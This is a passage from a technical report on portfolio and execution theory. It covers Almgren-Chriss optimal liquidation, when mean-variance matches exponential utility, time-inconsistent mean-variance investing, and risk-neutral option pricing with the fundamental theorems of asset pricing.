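The seller's problem is now to find the path q with the smallest I(q), which involves no probability. Suppose the cost function is quadratic, L(ρ) = ηρ², as in the original Almgren-Chriss model, and the volume is constant. Since v = -q', the integrand is (η/V)q'² + ½γσ²q². At the best path, a small change h(t) that is zero at both ends must leave I unchanged to first order, so

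∫[(2η/V)q'h' + γσ²qh] dt = 0.

Integrating the first term by parts replaces q'h' by -q''h. For the result to be zero whatever h is, q must satisfy q'' = λ²q, with λ² = γσ²V/(2η). The solution that starts at q₀ and ends at zero is

q(t) = q₀ · sinh(λ(T - t)) / sinh(λT),

where sinh(x) is (exp(x) - exp(-x))/2. The rate λ rises with risk aversion, volatility and market volume, and falls with the cost coefficient η.

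Let the price have a standard deviation of $0.60 over the day, the market volume be 4 million shares, and η be 0.1. Then λ² is 7.2 million times γ. Selling at an even pace makes the fund 5% of the market and costs half a cent per share, or $1,000 in total. The best schedules for three levels of risk aversion are:

| γ (per dollar) | Shares left at midday | Expected execution cost | Standard deviation of proceeds |
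|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | $1,000 | $69,300 |
| 0.0000003 | 39% | $1,070 | $61,200 |
| 0.000003 | 10% | $2,330 | $39,300 |

A nearly risk-neutral seller trades at an even pace because that is the cheapest way to sell. With γ = 0.0000003 (a risk tolerance of about $3.3 million), the certainty equivalent of the best schedule is only $86 higher than that of the even pace. With ten times the risk aversion, the difference is about $3,550, and the fund sells most of the shares in the first hours.

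The quadratic cost function is convenient but probably too steep. Guéant, Lasry and Pu (2014), in *A convex duality method for optimal liquidation with participation constraints*, model the cost per share as proportional to a power of the seller's share of volume. They put realistic exponents between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 1 in the quadratic model. Finding the best schedule then usually requires numerical computation, but the reduction to mean-variance does not depend on the form of L. A fixed charge per share, such as half the bid-ask spread, does not change the schedule for a single stock. The smallest value of I(q) also sets the discount at which a dealer with exponential utility would take over the whole block.

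### Why reacting to prices does not help

The schedules in the table are the best ones that the fund can fix in the morning. In the Almgren-Chriss model, a fund with exponential utility cannot do better than the best deterministic schedule by reacting to the price during the day, for example by speeding up after a fall or waiting for a recovery. Schied and Schöneborn proved this in *Optimal Portfolio Liquidation for CARA Investors*. *Optimal Basket Liquidation for CARA Investors is Deterministic* (Schied, Schöneborn and Tehranchi, 2010) extended the theorem to several assets and a very general model of how trades affect prices.

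Guéant gives a short proof for the model above, using an idea from the 2010 paper. Take any strategy, including one that reacts to prices. The formula for X still holds, although q and v are now random, so

E[exp(-γX)] = exp(-γq₀S₀) · E[exp(γ∫V·L(v/V) dt) · exp(-γσ∫q dW)].

The seller wants this to be as small as possible. Define

Z = exp(-γσ∫q dW - ½γ²σ²∫q² dt).

Over a single instant, the holding q is known and the shock dW is normal, so the formula for normal payoffs gives E[exp(-γσq dW)] = exp(½γ²σ²q² dt). The second term in Z cancels this growth at every instant, and Z has an expectation of exactly one. (This step requires a bound on the holding.) A positive variable with expectation one can serve as a set of weights on outcomes, so it defines new probabilities Q. Replacing exp(-γσ∫q dW) by Z · exp(½γ²σ²∫q² dt) gives

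E[exp(-γX)] = exp(-γq₀S₀) · E^Q[exp(γ·I(q))].

The formula no longer contains the price shocks. I(q) is the same quantity as before, computed for whichever path the holding takes. That path starts at q₀ and ends at zero, so the seller could have chosen it in advance as a schedule, and its I(q) is at least I(q*), where q* is the best schedule. This holds for every path, so it also holds for the average under Q, and no strategy gives a smaller E[exp(-γX)] than q* does.

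The algebra works out this way because price moves during the day give the seller no useful information. They change the seller's wealth, which doesn't matter with exponential utility, and they don't help predict later moves. The seller's problem at midday therefore depends only on the number of shares and the time left.

The theorem holds under many changes to the model. Guéant and colleagues prove it for several correlated stocks, with a cap on the seller's share of market volume, and with volatility and volume that vary during the day in a way known beforehand. It also holds for trading at discrete times. In one of their examples, a fund selling one stock sells faster if it is also selling a second, positively correlated stock, because the second position adds to its risk. In another, the fund owns only the first stock but may trade the second. It sells the second stock short to offset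 part of the risk and buys it back by the end of the day, so it can sell the first more slowly. Both trades still follow a schedule fixed at the start. Monin (2014), in *Hedging Market Risk in Optimal Liquidation*, finds closed-form schedules for a similar hedge with a liquid proxy asset. *Optimal Portfolios of Illiquid Assets* (2016) contains a corresponding theorem for an investor who chooses a portfolio of assets that are costly to trade.

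A fixed schedule can be optimal even when exponential utility does not reduce to mean-variance. Løkka and Xu (2020), in *Optimal liquidation for a risk averse investor*, replace Brownian motion with a Lévy process, whose changes over separate periods are still independent but may include jumps. They also drop the deadline and model the buyers' orders directly. The same change of probabilities works, except that ½γ²σ²q² becomes K(-γq), where K(θ) is the logarithm of E[exp(θL)] and L is the price change over one unit of time. The optimal strategy is still a fixed schedule, but K depends on the whole distribution of price changes. If the position is so large that K(-γq) is infinite, the seller has to sell a block at once to reduce the position. Løkka and Xu compare the schedules from a Brownian price and from a jump model, the variance-gamma process. The schedules are similar when the seller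 is not very risk averse, and they differ more as risk aversion and the size of the position grow.

### Where the theorem fails

The proof compares every path with a single best schedule, so it needs I(q) to depend on nothing random except the path of q. Guéant notes that the proof fails under geometric Brownian motion. The risk term there, ½γσ²q²S², includes the price S, so the remaining shares carry more dollar risk after the price rises. This hardly matters over a day. If the shares cost $40, a daily standard deviation of $0.60 is 1.5%, so the dollar volatility at the close will usually be within a few per cent of its morning value. Løkka and Xu cite studies finding that arithmetic price models approximate geometric ones well. I would not rely on that approximation for a sale that takes a year.

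The theorem also fails when market volume is random, because the cost V·L(v/V) then depends on the realized volume. A seller does better by trading more when volume is high than by following a schedule fixed in advance.

The reduction also fails for other utility functions, because gains and losses early in the day change the seller's risk aversion, and so the best selling speed for the rest of the day. Schied and Schöneborn (2008), in *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*, report that without a deadline, deterministic strategies maximise expected utility only for utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion. They strongly believe the same is true with a deadline.

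An unknown drift is another exception, even with exponential utility. If an investor doesn't know a stock's average return, a price rise is evidence that the return is high, so past prices help predict future returns. Pohlschmidt and Zhu (2026), in *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, compare an investor who learns from prices with one who keeps the initial belief. Both have exponential utility and start with the same normal belief about the drift. Judged by that belief, learning always has positive value, but it can hurt for particular values of the drift. If both investors start with the position that someone who knew the drift would choose, updating only moves the learner away from it, and the investor who never learns does better.

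The two criteria also differ inside the original model. Almgren and Julian Lorenz found that a seller who reacts to prices can improve the mean-variance score of the proceeds, judged at the start of trading. For instance, the seller can trade faster after a price rise and so spend part of the gain on execution costs, which reduces the variance by lowering the best outcomes. Schied and Schöneborn point out that this strategy lowers expected exponential utility. The proceeds are no longer normal once the seller reacts to prices, so the formula linking the two criteria no longer applies. In the liquidation problem, maximizing the mean-variance score therefore gives the best strategy for exponential utility only if we restrict the choice to fixed schedules.

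### Payoffs that are not normal

For other distributions, mean-variance gives the first two terms of a series. The cumulants of a payoff, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, are the coefficients in

ln E[exp(θX)] = κ₁θ + κ₂θ²/2 + κ₃θ³/6 + κ₄θ⁴/24 + …

The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive when large gains are more likely than large losses. The fourth is the average fourth power of that distance minus three times the squared variance, and measures how heavy the tails are. Setting θ = -γ and dividing by -γ gives the certainty equivalent:

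C = κ₁ - (γ/2)κ₂ + (γ²/6)κ₃ - (γ³/24)κ₄ + …

The series converges for small enough γ if E[exp(θX)] is finite for all θ in some open interval around zero. For a normal payoff, every cumulant after the second is zero, so the series reduces to the exact mean-variance formula.

In the coin flip for $100, the third cumulant is zero because the flip is symmetric, and the fourth is -12.5 million. With γ = 0.01, the fourth-order term adds $0.52 to the mean-variance value of $37.50, giving $38.02, about three cents above the exact $37.99. The mean-variance value is close because the flip has no skew and its tails are short.

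Mean-variance does much worse with the payoff Y = b(W² - 1), which the trader with 2bW shares earned. Its mean is zero and its variance is 2b². With γ = 1 the mean-variance premium is b², the same for b and -b. The exact premium is ln E[exp(-Y)], and a Gaussian integral like the one at the start gives

b - ½ ln(1 + 2b),

provided that 1 + 2b is positive. Ewald (2026), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large: Beyond Arrow-Pratt*, derives a more general version, for payoffs with a linear and a quadratic part.

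| b | Mean-variance premium | Exact premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| -0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| -0.4 | 0.16 | 0.405 |
| -0.5 | 0.25 | infinite |

For b = 0.04 and b = -0.04, the mean-variance premium is within about 6% of the exact one. For b = 0.4 it is about 50% too large, because the mean-variance formula penalizes the chance of a large gain. For b = -0.4 it is less than half the exact premium. Including the third cumulant, 8b³, changes these two estimates to 0.075 and 0.245, which are closer but still inaccurate. At b = -0.5 the expectation of exp(-Y) is infinite, as in the breakdown of the risk-sensitive controller. A trader with γ = 1 who holds -W shares, selling after rises and buying after falls, has an expected utility of minus infinity, although the variance of the gain is only 0.5.

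The equation for C in the previous section gives another way to see the error. When shocks are Brownian and nobody trades, the exponential premium is γ/2 times the expected total of the squared moves in C between now and T. The mean-variance premium is the same expression with the forecast E_t[X] in place of C, because the variance of the payoff is the expected total of the squared moves in its forecast. The two premiums therefore agree if C and the forecast move together. They do for a normal payoff with a fixed schedule of shocks, since C is then the forecast minus an amount that depends only on the date. For the quadratic payoff with γ = 1, a shock at time t moves C by 1/(1 + 2b(1 - t)) times as much as it moves the forecast. Near the start of the day that factor is 0.56 for b = 0.4 and 5 for b = -0.4.

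A small variance is not enough to make the approximation good. Ewald considers a gamble that loses an amount a with a tiny probability p and otherwise wins just enough to make its mean zero. As p goes to zero the variance vanishes, yet under exponential utility the ratio of the exact premium to the mean-variance premium approaches

2(exp(γa) - 1 - γa)/(γa)²,

which is always greater than one. Suppose γ = 0.01 and the gamble loses $1,000 with a probability of one in a million. Its variance is about 1, so the mean-variance premium is half a cent. The exact premium is $2.18. Pratt's derivation excludes this case, because it assumes that the average cubed size of the gamble, ignoring signs, shrinks faster than the variance. Here both are proportional to p. What matters is the size of the possible loss compared with the risk tolerance 1/γ, which is $100 in this example. For a loss of $10 the limiting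 ratio is only 1.03.

| Mean-variance is | When |
|---|---|
| Exact | The payoff is normal; or prices follow arithmetic Brownian motion and the strategies fix share holdings in advance. In the liquidation problem, the best fixed schedule is then the best strategy of any kind. |
| Approximate | All plausible losses and gains are small compared with 1/γ; or prices are geometric but the horizon is short, as in a one-day sale. |
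| Wrong | The payoff is strongly skewed or includes rare losses that are large compared with 1/γ; or the comparison includes strategies that react to prices. |
| Meaningless as an approximation | E[exp(-γX)] is infinite, as for the quadratic payoff at b = -0.5, or for an unhedged seller of a call on a lognormal stock price at any γ. |

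## The case for using mean-variance directly

This report has so far treated mean-variance as an approximation to exponential utility. Many of its users defend it as a criterion in its own right and don't accept exponential utility as the standard for judging it.

When Harry Markowitz proposed mean-variance for choosing portfolios in 1952, part of its appeal was how little an investor had to estimate. With 40 stocks there are 40 means, 40 variances and 780 covariances, and these give the mean and variance of every possible portfolio. Mean and variance are also easier to explain than expected utility. An expected utility of -0.73 would mean nothing to most clients, but an adviser can tell them that a portfolio should gain $62.50 over ten years with a standard deviation of $79, and they can dispute either number.

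An exponential certainty equivalent depends on the whole distribution, including losses too rare to appear in any sample. For example, with γ = 0.01, a gamble that loses $1,000 with a probability of one in a million has an exact risk premium of $2.18. If the true probability is two in a million, the premium is $4.31, and no realistic data set could distinguish the two cases. A defender of mean-variance would say that the exponential figure is therefore falsely precise. But the mean-variance premium of half a cent doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the rare loss almost no weight. Both criteria also need the mean, which is harder to estimate than the variance. With 20% volatility, 25 years of data leave a standard error of 4 percentage points on a stock's average yearly return, nearly as large as the 5-point premium in the Merton example.

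Mean-variance can also price payoffs that exponential utility cannot. Suppose someone sells a one-year call option with a $100 strike on a $100 stock and does not hedge. The stock price is lognormal with 20% volatility and no drift, and interest is zero. The seller's expected exponential utility is minus infinity for every γ, so no price is high enough to make the sale worthwhile. The payoff has mean $7.97 and variance 173, so a mean-variance seller with γ = 0.01 charges $8.83.

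### Hedging error and insurance

Variance has a particular advantage for someone who has sold a contract and can hedge only part of it. In 1986, Hans Föllmer and Dieter Sondermann proposed choosing the hedge that minimises the average squared gap between the portfolio and the payoff, and Martin Schweizer and others built a large literature on the idea. Over one period, the best hedge comes from a linear regression of the payoff on the change in the stock price.

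For the option to buy at $100 when a $100 stock is equally likely to end at $130, $100 or $70, the regression gives a hedge of half a share and a starting sum of $10. The seller ends up $5 short if the stock moves in either direction and $10 ahead if it stays put. The hedge reduces the variance of the result from 200 to 50. Because regression is linear, the hedge for a book of contracts is the sum of the hedges for each one, so a bank can work them out separately. Exponential utility does not generally allow this. However, the squared criterion counts the $10 surplus as a larger error than the $5 shortfall.

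Researchers also use mean-variance to design insurance. *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (Han and Li, 2026) models a customer and an insurer who both have mean-variance preferences. Claims arrive at random and can be heavy-tailed, as long as their sizes have a finite mean and variance. The premium is 1 + ξ times the expected payout, where ξ is the loading. Keeping a loss of y saves the customer ξy on average and adds γy²/2 to the variance penalty. The marginal saving equals the marginal penalty when γy = ξ, so the best policy has a deductible of ξ/γ and covers everything above it. With a 20% loading and γ = 0.001, the deductible is $200. A customer with exponential utility would choose ln(1 + ξ)/γ, or $182.

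### Why the investor abandons the plan

Exponential utility is time consistent because of the rule of iterated expectations. Variance follows a different rule. For a time s between t and the final date,

Var_t(X) = E_t[Var_s(X)] + Var_t(E_s[X]).

The last term is the uncertainty at time t about what the forecast will be at s. The investor knows the forecast by time s, so the term drops out of the calculation. The investor therefore has a reason to reduce it at t but not at s.

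Take the stock that rises 10% in a day with probability 0.6 and falls 10% otherwise, with γ = 0.01 and two days to trade. Over a single day, the mean-variance investor would hold $208 and the exponential investor $203. The plan with the best mean-variance score over both days also minimises E[(K - X)²] for a suitable target K, which here is $108.51 above starting wealth. Each day the investor therefore holds twice the gap between K and current wealth, since the stock's average return divided by its average squared return is 0.02/0.01 = 2.

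| Behaviour | First day | Second day after a rise | Second day after a fall | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the best initial plan | $217 | $174 | $260 | $4.253 |
| Choose the best initial plan, then re-optimise | $217 | $208 | $208 | $4.163 |
| Anticipate re-optimising | $208 | $208 | $208 | $4.167 |

The committed investor holds more after a loss and less after a gain, which narrows the gap between the forecasts in the two cases. That gap no longer matters on the second day, so someone who applies the same criterion again then will hold $208 after either a loss or a gain.

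The rows correspond to three types of people that Robert Strotz distinguished in 1955, according to *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The naive person keeps re-optimising without expecting to, and gets the lowest score in this example. The precommitted person makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. The sophisticated person cannot commit to a plan, so they choose today's action knowing what their later selves will do.

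### Commitment

Defenders of commitment reply that the initial plan really is the best, and that an institution can bind itself to follow it. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) consider commitment a good fit for pension plans. But they also report the objection that after the first step, a real investor will be on only one of the many possible paths and may want to depart from the plan.

The value of commitment grows with the horizon. In the Merton example, with a 5-point premium, 20% volatility and γ = 0.01, commitment raises the mean-variance score of access to the stock from $3.13 to $3.22 over one year, from $31.25 to $43.41 over ten years, and from $94 to $276 over thirty years. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) finds the same pattern in a model with discrete trading dates. It also argues that the uncommitted solution should not be called time consistent, because it isn't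 optimal for the original problem.

The thirty-year figure is less attractive than it looks. The committed investor holds stock in proportion to how far wealth is below the target, and so bets more after every loss. In this model final wealth equals the target minus a lognormal amount, so gains are capped, losses are unlimited, and the plan's expected exponential utility is minus infinity for every γ. The plan's high score comes from this lopsided distribution, which variance measures badly.

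### Equilibrium among later selves

Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, used dynamic programming to solve the problem of the investor who cannot commit. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, generalised the approach to many time-inconsistent problems. They imagine a separate player at each date, who controls only that date's action. A strategy is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating when all later players follow it. In continuous time a single player acts for zero time and so can't affect anything. They therefore let the player deviate over a short interval of length h, divide the gain by h, and require that the limit is not positive as h goes to zero.

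The variance formula shows what this means for an investor with constant μ, σ and interest rate r. Let g(t, x) be the expected final wealth under the equilibrium strategy. Over a short interval, today's score equals the expected score of the next self minus γ/2 times the variance of the change in g. If a is the number of dollars in the stock, that variance is a²σ²g_x² per unit of time, so the equilibrium score V satisfies

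V_t + max over a of { (rx + a(μ - r))V_x + ½a²σ²V_xx - (γ/2)a²σ²g_x² } = 0.

A dollar today becomes exp(r(T - t)) dollars at T. Trying functions that are linear in wealth gives V_x = g_x = exp(r(T - t)) and V_xx = 0. The maximum is then at

a = (μ - r) · exp(-r(T - t)) / (γσ²),

which is exactly the holding that exponential utility gives. The equilibrium score also equals the exponential certainty equivalent, exp(r(T - t))x + (μ - r)²(T - t)/(2γσ²). So an investor with these constant coefficients who cannot commit has no practical reason to prefer one criterion to the other. The equilibrium holding ignores wealth too, and the usual complaint about exponential utility applies equally to it.

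The two strategies no longer match when μ and σ depend on a random quantity Y. With zero interest, the exponential investor adds a position of -(ρβ/σ)C_y to offset changes in Y, where C is the certainty equivalent of future trading, β is the size of the shocks to Y, and ρ is their correlation with the stock. In the mean-variance equilibrium, the forecast g replaces C, and the position is -(ρβ/σ)g_y. If the market is complete, g_y is exactly twice C_y, so the mean-variance investor's hedge is twice as large. This is because the forecast includes the whole expected gain from future trading, while the certainty equivalent subtracts half of it for risk. Basak and Chabakauri calibrated their model and found that the mean-variance hedging positions are economically significant.

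Equilibrium also raises problems that ordinary optimisation does not. Björk and colleagues warn that a problem may have several equilibria. *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control* (2015) proves that the equilibrium is unique for a version of the mean-variance problem in a complete market, even with random coefficients. Results are harder to obtain in incomplete markets. Cao and colleagues study an investor who subtracts a variance penalty from the exponential utility of log returns (power utility of wealth in another form). They could prove existence only when the stock and the random factor are uncorrelated or when trading is capped. For a small correlation ρ, they construct an approximate equilibrium with an error of order ρ².

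### Refusing a free gift

Suppose someone offers a free ticket that pays $100 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, so it can't lose money. With γ = 0.05, its mean is $10 and its variance is 900, so its mean-variance score is 10 - 0.025 × 900 = -12.5. Having no ticket scores zero, so someone who maximizes this score would refuse the ticket. Its exponential certainty equivalent is -20 ln(0.9 + 0.1 exp(-5)) = $2.09.

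Raising a payoff by a small amount d in an outcome with probability p raises the mean by pd. It also raises the variance by about 2pd times how far that outcome lies above the mean. The score therefore improves only if the outcome lies less than 1/γ (here $20) above the mean. Among tickets with a 10% chance of a prize, the one that pays $22.22 has the highest score, $1.11. The score falls to zero at a prize of $44.44 and is negative beyond that.

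The same defect can distort investment. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, consider an asset that returns -3%, -1%, 1%, 3% or 5%, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They then raise only the best return and recompute how much an investor with γ = 10 per unit of wealth should hold, as a multiple of wealth. Here are some of their results beside the holding under exponential utility with the same γ:

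| Best return | Mean-variance | Monotone mean-variance | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.12 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| 200% | 0.06 | 1.84 | 1.58 |

All three investors buy less of the asset as it improves. This is reasonable up to a point, because a smaller holding gives the same gain in the best case. Only the mean-variance investor keeps reducing the holding until it is almost zero.

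The third column shows the repair that Maccheroni and colleagues propose. Their monotone mean-variance criterion gives a payoff the highest mean-variance score that one could reach by throwing some of the money away. The free ticket then scores $1.11, because its owner can discard everything above $22.22. The criterion agrees with ordinary mean-variance whenever no outcome lies more than 1/γ above the mean. It also has a formula much like the entropy formula for exponential utility:

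min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/2γ)(E_P[(dQ/dP)²] - 1) },

where dQ/dP is the ratio of the alternative probabilities to the stated ones. For the free ticket, the worst Q gives no chance of winning, and the penalty alone accounts for the $1.11. Within its sensible range, then, mean-variance is also a form of caution about the model, with a different penalty from relative entropy.

*Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) extends this to trading over time, for assets whose returns are independent from one period to the next. The investor stops buying stock once wealth reaches a ceiling. Wealth can pass the ceiling only through an upward jump, so if prices move continuously there is never any surplus to discard. Consistent with this, *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* proves that the ordinary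 and monotone criteria have the same optimal strategies in its continuous-time model. The reply to the free-gift objection is therefore strong for an investor who trades frequently in a market without large jumps. The monotone criterion does not fix time inconsistency, though, and Černý and colleagues note that it makes dynamic programming no easier.

When mean-variance is used to price a contract, its flaws affect buyers and sellers differently. A seller who doesn't hedge gains at most the premium, so the best outcome exceeds the average by no more than the expected claim. Mean-variance is therefore unlikely to make this seller refuse a free gift unless the expected claim is larger than 1/γ. Buyers of options and lottery tickets are more likely to refuse one. The seller's problem is that variance understates rare large losses.

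### Both criteria in one trading model

Deng, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Kyle meets time-inconsistency*, combine exponential utility with a mean-variance criterion. In their model, an informed trader knows what a share will be worth at the end of trading, while other people trade at random. A risk-neutral market maker sees only the total order flow and sets the price to the share's expected value given that flow. Trading faster earns the informed trader more now but reveals the information sooner. The trader's objective is the exponential certainty equivalent of final wealth, with risk aversion γ, minus δ/2 times the variance of that wealth. The variance term makes the problem time inconsistent, so Deng and colleagues look for an equilibrium among the trader's later selves.

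If both γ and δ are zero, the incentives to trade now and to wait balance exactly, and price impact is constant. A positive value of either one makes waiting less attractive, because random orders may push the price towards the true value before the trader has profited. The trader then trades more aggressively early on. The market maker knows this and lets the price respond more strongly to early orders. In units where the constant price impact is 1, the solutions give:

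| Trader's objective | Price impact at the start | Price impact at the end | Share of the uncertainty resolved by halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Exponential utility, γ = 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 62% |
| Mean-variance, δ = 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.76 | 64% |

In these units, the initial price impact equals the trader's initial buying rate per dollar of mispricing, so compared with the risk-neutral trader, the exponential trader starts 28% faster and the mean-variance trader 37% faster. Both also take more of their profit early. Deng and colleagues find a stronger shift when γ and δ are both 0.5 than with either alone.

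Mean-variance has the larger effect here because its risk penalty depends on moves in expected profit, while the exponential penalty depends only on moves in the trader's own valuation of the position. At the start of trading, a shock moves expected profit by 22% more than it moves that valuation. The difference between the two criteria is still small compared with the difference between either one and risk neutrality. Deng and colleagues caution that the change from δ = 0 to δ > 0 does not isolate the effect of time inconsistency, because it also makes the trader more risk-averse. Isolating that effect would require comparing the equilibrium with a trader who has the same γ and δ but can commit to a strategy at the start.

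## The case for risk-neutral valuation

Risk-neutral valuation bases the price of a contract on the prices of other things that trade, whereas under mean-variance and exponential utility the price depends on how much someone dislikes risk. Despite its name, the method doesn't assume that anyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected money. Its prices usually differ from the ones a risk-neutral person would work out from the actual probabilities.

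Suppose a stock costs $100 today and will be worth $120 or $90 tomorrow. Cash earns no interest. A call option struck at $100 pays $20 if the stock rises and nothing if it falls. If the two moves are equally likely, the expected payoff is $10, and a risk-neutral agent who couldn't trade the stock would pay up to $10 for the option. But anyone who can trade the stock can buy two thirds of a share for $66.67, using $60 of borrowed money and $6.67 of their own. If the stock rises, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the holding is worth $60, which leaves nothing. These are the same payoffs as the option's, so the option must also cost $6.67.

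If the chance of a rise were 90%, the expected payoff would be $18, but the option would still cost $6.67. Even the risk-neutral agent wouldn't pay more than that, because the portfolio has the same payoff and costs $6.67. The odds affect the option's price only through the stock price. If investors became more optimistic, they would probably bid the stock up, and the option would rise with it.

### What the adjusted probabilities mean

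There is a shortcut to the same price. Look for a probability q of a rise that makes the stock's expected value tomorrow equal to its price today:

120q + 90(1 - q) = 100, so q = 1/3.

The option's expected payoff under this probability is $20/3, or $6.67. The shortcut works because, under q, the stock and cash are both worth on average tomorrow what they cost today, so the same is true of every portfolio of the two. One of those portfolios pays exactly what the option pays. With an interest rate r, and a stock that is multiplied by either u or d, Lorig gives the general formulas:

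q = (1 + r - d)/(u - d)

price = [q × (payoff after a rise) + (1 - q) × (payoff after a fall)] / (1 + r).

The probabilities q and 1 - q make up the pricing measure. They are prices and need not match anyone's forecast. One thirtieth of a share, bought with $3 of borrowed money and 33 cents of one's own, pays $1 if the stock rises and nothing if it falls. So q is today's price of receiving $1 if the stock rises.

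The $6.67 price also includes a charge for risk. With even odds, the stock returns 5% on average and the option returns 50%. The option is equivalent to $66.67 of stock bought with $6.67 of one's own money and $60 of borrowed money, so it has ten times the stock's risk and ten times its average return. The method prices the option to earn the same reward per unit of risk that investors already get on the stock.

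*Option Pricing* (Cox, Ross and Rubinstein, 1979) turned this one-step argument into a standard way to value options by chaining many short steps together.

### Trading continuously

The older and more famous result, from 1973, is for continuous trading. As Schachermayer recounts in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, actuaries had by then taken expected values under adjusted probabilities for centuries, and Louis Bachelier had priced options that way in 1900. The new idea was that trading the stock could replicate the option, and Black and Scholes credited it to Robert Merton in a footnote.

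Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, started from the principle that nobody should be able to make sure profits by combining options with their underlying stocks. Let the stock follow dS = μS dt + σS dW, and let f(t, S) be the option's value. Itô's formula gives

df = (f_t + ½σ²S²f_SS) dt + f_S dS.

A trader who holds f_S shares, and keeps the rest of the portfolio's value in cash at rate r, gains f_S dS + r(f - S·f_S) dt. The stock terms are identical. The portfolio therefore keeps pace with the option if the other terms match too:

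f_t + rS·f_S + ½σ²S²f_SS = rf.

The average return μ cancels, and the derivation uses no utility function. For a one-year call struck at $100 on a $100 stock, with 20% volatility and no interest, the price is $7.97, and the trader starts by holding 0.54 of a share. If the stock returns 5% a year on average, the option's expected payoff is $10.99, but replicating it still costs $7.97.

### The fundamental theorems

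In the next decade, economists and mathematicians worked out when this kind of pricing is possible. Harrison and Kreps (1979), in *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets*, connected it to economic equilibrium by asking when at least one person who prefers more money to less has a best trading plan at given prices. If the prices allowed a riskless profit, such a person would always want more of it and so have no best plan. They showed, under technical conditions, that at least one such person has a best plan exactly when a pricing measure exists.

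Harrison and Pliska then proved the version that textbooks call the first fundamental theorem. In a market with finitely many outcomes and trading dates, there is no arbitrage (riskless profit from nothing) if and only if there is a pricing measure that gives positive probability to every outcome that can happen.

One direction is easy to prove. Under a pricing measure, a portfolio that costs nothing has an average payoff of zero, so if it can never lose money, it can never make money either.

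The other direction can be proved geometrically. Write the gain from one share as a point with one coordinate per outcome, here (20, -10). Someone who starts with nothing can obtain any multiple of this point, and these multiples form a line through the origin. No arbitrage means that every point on the line except the origin has a negative coordinate. The line then has a perpendicular direction whose coordinates are all positive, here (1, 2), since 20 × 1 - 10 × 2 = 0. Rescaling this direction so that its coordinates sum to one gives the pricing measure, (1/3, 2/3). If the stock could only go to $120 or $105, the line would run through (20, 5), and any perpendicular direction would have one negative coordinate. No pricing measure would exist, and anyone could profit by borrowing to buy the stock. With more assets and dates, the line becomes a higher-dimensional plane, and a separation theorem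 shows that a perpendicular direction with positive coordinates exists.

The second theorem is that an arbitrage-free market is complete if and only if it has exactly one pricing measure. Harrison and Pliska gave a condition for completeness in continuous time in *Martingales and stochastic integrals in the theory of continuous trading* (1981), and added the link to uniqueness in *A stochastic calculus model of continuous trading* (1983). Geometrically, with two outcomes, the line of trading gains has only one perpendicular direction, so there is only one pricing measure. If a stock can go from $100 to $130, $100 or $70, the line runs through (30, 0, -30), and every measure (q, 1 - 2q, q) with q between 0 and ½ is perpendicular to it. A payoff that trading cannot replicate can have a different average under each of these measures.

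Some payoffs in an incomplete market still have a single price. Pliska (2010), in *The Harrison-Pliska Story*, explains that trading can replicate a payoff if and only if every pricing measure gives it the same value. In the three-outcome market, a commitment to buy the stock for $95 pays $35, $5 or -$25. Its average under each pricing measure is 35q + 5(1 - 2q) - 25q = $5, regardless of q.

In continuous time, the theorems have to exclude strategies such as doubling the stake after every loss, which is sure to win if the gambler has unlimited credit and can bet infinitely often in a day. They also require a condition slightly stronger than no arbitrage. David Kreps called this condition "no free lunch", and it rules out strategies that come arbitrarily close to a riskless profit.

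### Why traders and accountants like it

A bank that sells a replicable option doesn't need to choose a γ, so its traders and risk managers don't have to agree on one. Two banks with the same market data and model get the same price, which matters when they have to agree on how much collateral one owes the other. An auditor can also check the price by redoing the calculation.

Risk-neutral prices also add, so the price of a portfolio is the sum of the prices of its contracts. One hundred of the $6.67 calls cost $667, and a bank can value a book of thousands of contracts one at a time. Certainty equivalents don't add this way. To someone with γ = 0.01, the coin flip for $100 is worth $37.99, but two tickets on the same flip are worth $56.62 together.

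The method's other great advantage is that a hedger finds out when it is wrong. Suppose a trader sells an option at a price based on volatility σ₀, hedges with f_S shares, and the stock's actual volatility turns out to be σ. Putting the pricing equation for σ₀ into Itô's formula, with no interest, gives the trader's gain over each instant:

½(σ₀² - σ²)S²f_SS dt.

The price does not depend on which way the stock is expected to move. A trader who sells the one-year call for $7.97 and then sees 25% volatility loses $1.98 on average if the stock has no drift, and the loss appears in the accounts week by week. Neuberger's *The Black-Scholes paper* goes further, arguing that Black and Scholes's real contribution was to show that exact replication requires knowing only the future variability of the price path, and that the probabilistic setting hides this. On this view, the seller has to forecast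 one number and can check the forecast against what happens. There is no comparable test of whether a bank has the right γ.

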